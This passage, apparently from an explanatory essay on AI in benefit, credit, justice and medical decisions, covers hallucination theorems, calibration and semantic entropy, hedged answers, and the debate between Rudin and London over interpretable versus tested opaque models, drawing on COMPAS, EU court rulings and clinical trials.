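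The proof also allows a model to reply "I don't know" to any number of questions. The diagonal argument applies only when the model answers a question from outside its training data. Xu and colleagues write that "if an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." Their theorem about individual models doesn't cover a model with a search engine or a database either, because these supply information about f that didn't come from training examples. They sensibly advise against letting unaided models make safety-critical decisions automatically, though the case for that advice doesn't depend on the theorem.

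Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) claim in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of a model's work, from collecting the training data to checking the finished answer, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination. Much of their argument rests on the halting problem, the result that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. They assume that a language model can simulate any other program. A method that always predicted whether the model would stop could then solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. From this they infer that a model can't check its answer in advance and might therefore generate anything. They make a similar argument about finding the right fact in a store of facts that they allow to grow towards infinity.

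These assumptions don't fit a working office. Its records are finite, and ordinary software limits the length of a chatbot's output, so the chatbot always stops. More importantly, "undecidable" means that no single method gets every case right, which doesn't tell us the probability of an error in any particular case. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that hallucination is unavoidable, but describes these arguments as mostly about detecting hallucinations with limited access to the truth. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their claim with a prompt whose correct answer would have to begin at infinity. All the chatbots they tried failed, but a model could have replied that the task was impossible.

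Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but show that it implies little about error rates. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it errs less than once in a million uses.

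Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, for any f, some training method can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough training data. The amount needed can be absurdly large, because the proof uses a program that memorises the answers to all short questions, and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They offer the result only as a rebuttal. They argue that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument can't explain it.

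None of these theorems gives an error rate for a chatbot answering questions about benefit rules. Only measurement can do that.

### Calibration and discrimination

Yona and colleagues cite the impossibility proofs, but their own case is mostly empirical. It concerns short factual questions with a clear answer, put to a model without search tools. The hard ones are about obscure facts, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. They argue that models have improved on such questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at separating what they have stored from what they haven't. They conjecture that this separation is inherently difficult.

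A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors because right and wrong answers get the same score.

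Good calibration can therefore look more reassuring than it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 6 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, and it got 88.6% of the questions right. If it had reported 89% confidence every time, the gap would have been smaller, but the scores wouldn't have shown which answers were wrong.

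The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1. The model that reports 60% every time gets 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

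### Semantic entropy

A confidence score can come from the model's own estimate or from software that repeats the same question and measures how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed an influential version of the second method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their work is now more than two years old, and they tested it on models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4.

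Their method puts a question to the model ten times. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, then groups the answers by meaning: two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all go into one group. In the simplest version, p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the ten answers that fall into each group, and the semantic entropy is:

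H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split five and five, and 0.90 if they split six, three and one. A high value means the answer may be arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. When LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated these as different answers. Even so, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for a version that compared only exact wording. But it can't catch an error the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy H will then be 0.

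### What it costs to abstain

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what that means in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining problems came from the scores' limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The simulated model abstains when its confidence is below a cut-off, and raising the cut-off removes right answers along with wrong ones.

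At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, it meant discarding about 28%. The loss was negligible (under 5%) only at 0.95 or above. The table applies these figures to 100 questions.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
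| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | under 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At 0.71, the model has lost half of its right answers, and about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. With the same two distributions, lowering that error rate to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

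A real model also lost right answers when it could abstain. In the *Nature* comparison, allowing GPT-5-mini to abstain cut its wrong answers by 73% and its right ones by 27%. That loss was substantial, but smaller than the roughly 44% of right answers that the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have lost for the same reduction in errors.

The simulation has limits. Two models with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of right answers when they reduce errors, because a model that easily identifies the questions it is least likely to get right can avoid many errors while losing few right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors. The AUROCs they collected also come largely from older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range may not hold for the newest ones.

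### Matching the wording to the doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them, so that readers still get the right ones. Suppose a calibrated model has 100 answers, each at 60% confidence. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If it gives all of them with a hedge such as "probably", the reader gets the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones carry a warning.

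They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged falsehood doesn't count as one. Changing the definition doesn't make any of the 40 answers true, and hedging helps only if readers act differently when they see it.

Hedging every answer equally would be as useless as reporting 60% every time. Yona and colleagues want what they call faithful uncertainty, where the wording of each answer matches how consistently the model would give it. They measure consistency by asking the question k more times and counting the answers that contradict the original one:

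confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers)/k

They then use another language model to estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging by its wording alone. They call this estimate decisiveness. For a response that makes a single claim:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose four out of ten repeated answers contradict "KRAS G12C", so the confidence is 0.6. If the model states G12C without hedging and a reader would take it as certain, faithfulness is 0.6. If the model writes "probably G12C, but I'm not sure", and a reader would put that at 0.65, faithfulness rises to 0.95. When scores are averaged with equal weight for each confidence level, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

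They think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the wording only has to match the model's own behaviour, not the outside world. Developers can observe that behaviour by sampling.

### What a doctor or an official learns from it

If a faithful model hedges a diagnosis, the doctor learns that the model might well give a conflicting answer if she asked again. She can then order a test or consult a guideline before relying on the diagnosis. Yona and colleagues compare this to the trust people place in doctors, who aren't expected to know everything but should distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

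The official can infer from an unhedged answer only that the model would probably repeat it. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and think the only remedy is to give the model more knowledge. A model that misreads one employer's payslips the same way every time is perfectly faithful by this measure, but it will report the wrong hours without a hedge to warn the official.

Medical tests suggest this gap is serious. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured models' confidence by repeated sampling. The strongest models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy on its clinical problems. These models are now old, but the result shows that consistency across repeated answers can be a poor guide to truth on difficult cases.

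The doctor also can't tell from a faithful hedge how often such answers are right. Knowing that requires calibration, which can vary within one field, so the same "90% sure" can deserve less trust in one medical specialty than in another. In the tests by Boie and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points for questions in the best-calibrated specialty and 14.1 in the worst. Models did best on questions about skin and were systematically overconfident in social and preventive medicine.

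### Do users want hedged answers?

The worry that customers prefer confident answers applies to hedging as well as abstention. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be confined to one date or one line of code, and that their proposal isn't meant for creative writing. These limits would make hedges less irritating, but they don't show that people would choose a product that hedges.

The objection is weaker in an office, where the employer usually chooses the software and has to deal with its errors. People also seem to respond to hedges whether or not they enjoy reading them. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that stated uncertainty reduced users' overreliance on a model's answers.

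### Could better probes find the truth?

Models may already contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones, in which case researchers only need a better way to read it. They look for this signal with probes, small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A good enough probe would let the model withhold the answers it would get wrong and give the rest without expressing doubt.

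Yona and colleagues are sceptical because probes often work poorly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with a probe they used for comparison. It averaged an AUROC of 0.687 and got worse when its training questions came from a different data set. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models learned from training to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations.

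This evidence comes from existing probes and training methods, and it doesn't rule out better ones. Training has already produced large gains on a related task. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy, while fine-tuned models reached 59% to 66%. Yona and colleagues want the search for better probes to continue, though they doubt that one truth signal covers every obscure fact. If a probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on such facts, models could abstain while losing far fewer correct answers, and the case for hedging would be much weaker.

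### Decisions that cannot be hedged

A benefits office must decide whether to pay a claim, so someone or something has to turn an answer with a stated degree of doubt into a yes or a no. That requires a cut-off, which brings back the trade-off between errors and lost answers.

Hedging is more useful before the final decision. If a summary reads "the applicant probably worked 32 hours, but the payslip is unclear", the official can open the payslip, settle the question in a minute and base the decision on a fact, without a hedge. This works only if the claim can be checked. When the claim is a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, there is nothing to look up, and the loan officer has to decide using a probability.

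When software makes decisions without a person involved, no one reads its statements of doubt. The software can abstain and send doubtful cases to staff, but handling them takes working time. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, staff would receive 59 of every 100 cases.

### Why search tools do not remove the need

Yona and colleagues argue that a model still needs to recognise gaps in its knowledge even if it can look up any fact. Search means the model no longer has to hold every fact in its weights, but it creates the control problem of deciding when to search and how much to trust the results. They cite studies in which search agents, models that run their own searches, used their tools far more than they needed to.

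An office can avoid the question of when to search by making its software search every time. This is slower and more expensive, but may be acceptable for a decision about someone's income. It is harder to avoid the question of whether to trust the search result or the model's own answer. Suppose a search returns last year's income limit, while the model has learned this year's from its training data. A model with no usable measure of its own confidence may accept whatever the search returns or, in the reverse case, keep its own outdated answer.

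Tests that score only the final answer can hide this weakness. A model that searches for everything may score well as long as the search works, even if it has no reliable sign of its own doubt.

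## Two views on opaque models: replace them or test them

A confidence score indicates how far an official can trust an answer, but it gives her no reason she could check or pass on to the applicant. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that serious decisions should be made with models whose reasons anyone can read. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for models that have proved accurate in careful tests, whether or not their reasons can be read. Both made these arguments before ChatGPT existed, mainly about programs that predict reoffending or diagnose disease.

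### Why Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards

An office that wants both a powerful model and reasons for its decisions often settles for a post-hoc explanation. The developer builds a model nobody can follow, then a second, simpler one that imitates it and that a person can put into words. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the imitation can't always match the original, because if it did, the office could use the imitation alone. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the official can't tell which ones.

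Even an explanation that predicts a model's output correctly can give the wrong reason for it. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated in American data, a second model could imitate such a model quite well with the rule "this person will be arrested because he is black". A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the original model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a formula that included race to a commercial risk score and concluded that the score itself depended on race. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

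Her remedy is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. What counts as simple varies by field. For tables of facts about people, it usually means a few rules or a short list of points to add up.

The argument about perfect imitation is sound for explanations of a whole model, but it doesn't cover every true statement about a single decision. "With €1,000 less debt, the model would have approved this loan" may be exactly right, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt and running the model again. Only experiments can establish how often explanations mislead people in practice.

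### Three rules beside COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts use it in decisions on bail and parole. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the score is based on answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. It ranges from 1 to 10, and its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret.

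Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model anyone can read would do as well. Rudin was one of the authors. They used ProPublica's records of people who received a COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their program produced this list, in which the first rule that fits a person decides the case:

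1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. If the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

It looks like a rule of thumb from an old probation officer, but a program called CORELS found it by searching the data. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

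share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. At λ = 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 people out of the 6,217 in each training set. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, so there are some 1.8 million ways to pick and order three of them, and 211 million ways for four. CORELS avoids trying them all. Once the opening rules have misjudged some people, later rules can't rescue them, because the first matching rule has already decided those cases. If those mistakes and the price of the rules already add up to more than the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list with that opening. When nothing remains to be searched, it has proved that no list built from those conditions scores better on the training data.

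The team repeated this ten times, each time holding back a tenth of the 6,907 complete records for testing. The lists varied slightly between runs, mostly in the age bands.

| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Answers to 137 questions | Age, sex and number of earlier offences |
| Calculation | Trade secret | Three rules and a default |
| Average accuracy on the test records | 66.0% | 66.5% |
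| Price | Software licence | Free |

The half-point difference is not meaningful, since accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. Neither method is impressive, because only 46% of these people faced a new charge, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right 54% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants. Their predictions were right 62% of the time on average.

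The rule list isn't obviously fairer either. Like COMPAS, it wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, and more often missed white defendants who did face new charges. But readers can see how this happens even though the list doesn't use race. Two of its three rules count past crimes, and black defendants in the data had 4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. When Angelino and colleagues let the program use race, none of the best lists used it. A judge who thinks a count of past offences partly measures where the police patrol can object to a particular rule, whereas with COMPAS she would have to guess what to object to.

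COMPAS, however, may be secret without being complicated. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests a fairly simple formula, which would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result therefore shows that a readable model can match a secret one. The more important comparison is with models too complicated for people to follow. The rule lists also did about as well as one such type, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

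### Why a simple model often does as well

Rudin thinks a readable model can usually be as accurate as an opaque one when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as income, age and missed payments, though many people assume otherwise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It won a prize, and she reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the data.

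She suggests this is because a limited set of data isn't enough to identify one best model, and many quite different models fit it almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. That is a reason to look for one, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

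Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the best and worst methods differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data, correcting them and starting again.

Short models also give clerks fewer chances to mistype something. If each answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, the probability of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three answers it is 3%. Not every error changes the score, but Rudin cites cases where a typing error affected a bail decision.

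A judge can also see what a readable model leaves out and weigh it separately. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, so judges are supposed to do that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The three rules also leave out the current charge, but anyone who reads them can see that.

### Images and free text

Rudin's case is weakest where the input isn't a table. A rule about a single pixel in an X-ray means nothing, so a short list of such rules is no use. For images, she and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of the pictures they were trained on. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow by adding up how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

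This describes the model's decision more accurately than an explanation added afterwards, because the comparisons produce the answer. But a neural network computes each similarity, and nobody can follow that step. A radiologist could see that the network matched a shadow to an earlier tumour without learning why it rated the two as similar.

Free text, such as an applicant's letter, causes similar trouble because it isn't organized into columns. Rudin's New York data included written repair tickets, which her team turned into meaningful facts that a simple model could use. A benefits office could now have a language model extract such facts and leave the decision to a short list of rules. The rules would be readable, but if the language model misread 32 hours as 23, the office would apply them to the wrong number.

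Rudin proposed two laws. The stronger would forbid an opaque model for certain serious decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker would make organisations that introduce opaque models publish the accuracy of readable alternatives. The weaker law seems better because it would take a developer a few weeks' work and would replace a general argument about whether readable models are less accurate with a figure for the task at hand. Rudin says she has never found a serious decision that needed a complete black box, but her examples come mostly from criminal justice, credit, energy and structured medical records.

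### What a refused applicant must be told

Rudin complained that European law entitled people to an explanation without making clear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered part of that complaint.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

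A lender could try to escape both articles by having an employee approve whatever an outside credit agency's score suggests. The Court closed most of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency then owes the applicant an explanation. This makes sense because the lender often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

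In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had rated her, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. She sued again, and an expert appointed by the court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

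The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in February 2025. According to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a person's credit must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. Simply handing over an algorithm isn't suitable, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

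The EU's AI Act deals largely with the duties of developers and the organisations that use their systems, but Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers listed high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits and credit. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

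An office using an opaque model can easily supply some of this. It knows which data it entered, and it can rerun the model to find out what would have changed the result. Each answer is exact, but there may be many. An applicant might have qualified with €1,000 less debt, €150 more income a month, or two more years at the same address. The office chooses which one to tell her, and may choose one she can't act on. Rudin adds that the smallest change that would alter the result differs from person to person, and that its meaning may depend on facts outside the database.

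Explaining the principles the company actually applied is harder. An office that uses a points score can list the points, but one that uses a large neural network can offer only an approximation, which is the kind of explanation Rudin distrusts. A language model adds another difficulty, since chance or harmless changes in the wording of a letter can alter its answer. The Court didn't ban opaque models or require simple ones, but a readable model lets an office avoid the unsettled question of how rough an approximation judges will accept.

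### London's case for testing

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, and nobody is sure why it works. London argued in 2019 that doctors accept these drugs because experience and trials show that they help, and should treat diagnostic models the same way. A rule that every medical model must be explainable would sometimes make hospitals choose a less accurate model, and more diagnoses would be missed.

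Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because of a theory about how cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Researchers also had a theory that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though researchers had an explanation for why each should work. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a treatment works, and London sees no reason to give a plausible explanation from a model more weight.

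He also doubts that people would draw the right conclusions from a readable model. In one well-known case, a model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide whom to send home could have killed them. Supporters of readable models cite this case because the developers worried that an opaque model might hide such a pattern. London argues that the model correctly predicted who dies under normal care but was unsuitable for deciding who needs care, so the hospital should have specified the decision first and tested the model on that.

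His point about cause and effect also applies to Rudin's rule lists. Belonging to the age group in rule 1 doesn't cause a teenager to reoffend, and keeping him in jail until he is 21 wouldn't necessarily make him less likely to do so. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are only predictive and shouldn't guide policy.

Under London's scheme, a model would get something like a medicine label, listing the uses it has been tested for. Developers would test it on data from several places, compare it with current practice in a trial with patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

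### Decisions that need more than accuracy

The comparison between opaque models and drugs works best when everyone agrees on the goal. A patient with a headache wants it gone and can tell whether the aspirin helped. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that doctors often act without knowing why a treatment works, but argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to decide who gets scarce medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care to someone else can still object that the decision was unfair, however accurate the model is.

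Opacity is also a problem in disputes over ending treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that families and doctors often come into conflict because nobody has made clear whether treatment would be useless or is only too expensive. An opaque prediction makes this worse, although according to the article, better accuracy might make up for the opacity.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, goes further, arguing that a doctor who can't explain a decision gives worse care even if the model is reliable. He would limit black boxes to patients in desperate condition and to spellchecker-like uses, where the doctor can confirm the answer independently. The second exception is sensible and covers a lot of useful software. The first is harder to defend, because if a model is good enough for a dying patient, a patient with a treatable cancer has just as much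 interest in an accurate diagnosis.

Some doctors would accept less than Rudin demands. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and software more accurate together and help doctors justify what they do. If so, such explanations can be useful even though, as Rudin proves, they must sometimes be wrong. But a patient who wants to contest a decision may need to know whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

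The comparison with aspirin fits benefit claims less well than any of these cases. A decision to grant a claim is correct if the applicant meets the legal conditions, so the reason for the decision is part of what makes it correct.

### Handling a model like a trained dog

Perhaps people can learn to work with an opaque model without understanding how it works inside. Wood (2026), who also co-wrote the article on practical judgment, suggests in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people already work this way with dogs. A soldier can't see into an assault dog's mind, and the dog may ignore his orders, but after working with it for a long time he learns what makes it nervous and when to keep it on the leash. Wood would call people who work with opaque AI "handlers" instead of "users" and hold them responsible for what it does.

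Under the proposal, handlers would be present while developers train the system, see the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. They would also go with it into the field, help investigate failures and have a say in retraining. Wood thinks this teaches them more about when to distrust the system than a technical description would. Explanations might help too, but they could also make a handler ignore a well-founded suspicion.

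Wood admits the comparison is imperfect. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas a fault in networked software can appear in hundreds of machines at once. People also get too fond of their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

He calls the proposal a sketch, writes mainly about war, and reports no experiment in which handlers predicted failures better than ordinary users. The main doubt is whether offices can provide the feedback that makes a handler good. A dog handler sees at once whether the dog has found the explosive. An official who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it, so after a thousand such files she may be confident in her judgment of the model without having learned much about when it fails. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, and what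 she has learned about the old one may not apply to the new one.

Offices can still use part of the idea cheaply. They can't send caseworkers to watch a commercial model being trained, but they can let caseworkers try to make it fail before it goes live, using smudged payslips, two employers with the same name and letters in bad handwriting. They can also tell caseworkers later which of their decisions turned out to be wrong.

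### A sepsis alarm and a breast-screening trial

London's view depends on someone testing the model in the hospitals where it will be used. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one kind of machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word helps predict disease in a hospital where it appears but may be worthless in another. Testing on more images from the first hospital wouldn't reveal this.

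The classic example of a model that performed worse outside its maker's own tests is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software. Hundreds of hospitals used it to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

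Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the hospital's chosen setting, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, about two-thirds of the total. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all stays and 12% of those with an alarm, so staff had to examine eight patients for each one who had it. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version.

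Both sides can cite this case. The Michigan team exposed the failure without reading the model's formula, as London would expect, but only after the model was in use at hundreds of hospitals. A drug company could never have sold a medicine that way. Because the formula was secret, doctors outside the company couldn't inspect it and had only the company's own figures to go by until someone repeated the evaluation.

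Sweden's MASAI trial is an example of proper testing. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an opaque commercial program first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most scans and two read the riskiest, with the program's marks to help them.

In the 2025 results, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't necessarily benefit patients. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference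 could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a much higher rate with AI.

The trial is strong evidence for London's position. It showed that the program helped without anyone having to understand how it works, and the program reads images, the kind of input for which Rudin has the least to offer as a replacement. But the trial tested the program together with radiologists, who made the final decisions, so the result doesn't justify using the program alone. It also doesn't show how well the program would work with different scanners and a different population. The trial took years and involved about 106,000 women.

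### How many cases a test needs

The cost of testing rises quickly as the errors in question get rarer. Suppose a system's true error rate is p. The probability that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, an office needs a faultless run so long that a system with error rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

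The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The last column assumes, as before, that a person needs twenty minutes to check each case.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed without a single error | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 million hours |

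A national benefits office can easily staff a thousand hours of testing, which is about seven months' work for one person. A million hours would take one person some 600 years, and no office will do that much testing for a claims system. An office therefore can't show by testing alone that a disastrous error happens less than once in a million cases.

These figures are also the best case. One mistake in the run raises the number of cases needed to support an error rate below one in a thousand from 3,000 to about 4,700. The cases must be independent, and 3,000 payslips from one employer are closer to a single case. They must also resemble future cases. For the same assurance about a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the office needs 3,000 cases from that group, which means drawing 300,000 applicants at random or seeking out members of the group. If the supplier changes the model, the earlier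 results apply only to the old version.

A readable model avoids part of this burden. The three rules for predicting reoffending distinguish three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of earlier offences, which makes 18 combinations. A clerk can quickly work through all of them and know what the rules will predict for any person. No number of test cases gives that certainty about a neural network. But working through the combinations doesn't show whether the predictions are true. The Broward County list is easy to understand, but it is wrong about a third of the time, and only a comparison with what happened to people could have revealed that.

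### What each side can concede

Rudin's supporters can therefore accept London's tests for readable models too. They can also accept opaque models for images, at least until someone builds a readable one that performs as well in a trial like the Swedish one. Rudin's own position allows this, since she would ban a black box only where a readable model matches it.

London's supporters can give up opaque models wherever a readable one is equally accurate. He objects to choosing a readable model when that would mean worse health for patients, and in Broward County the readable model was no less accurate. His supporters can also accept that people are owed a reason for some decisions, as well as good average results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, reaches a position close to this. It finds a compelling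 case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

When an opaque model is somewhat more accurate but the person affected has a right to reasons, it may be better to compare the errors left after appeal than the errors made at the moment of decision. Suppose that out of 10,000 claims, a readable model gets 400 wrong and an opaque one 300. If applicants can see the readable model's mistakes and overturn a third of them, about 267 remain. If they can overturn only a tenth of the opaque model's mistakes, 270 remain. With a smaller difference in successful appeals, the opaque model would still be ahead. An office could find out which model is better for its own claims by running both on a sample and counting the errors left after appeal.

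## The view that safety must be designed into the whole system

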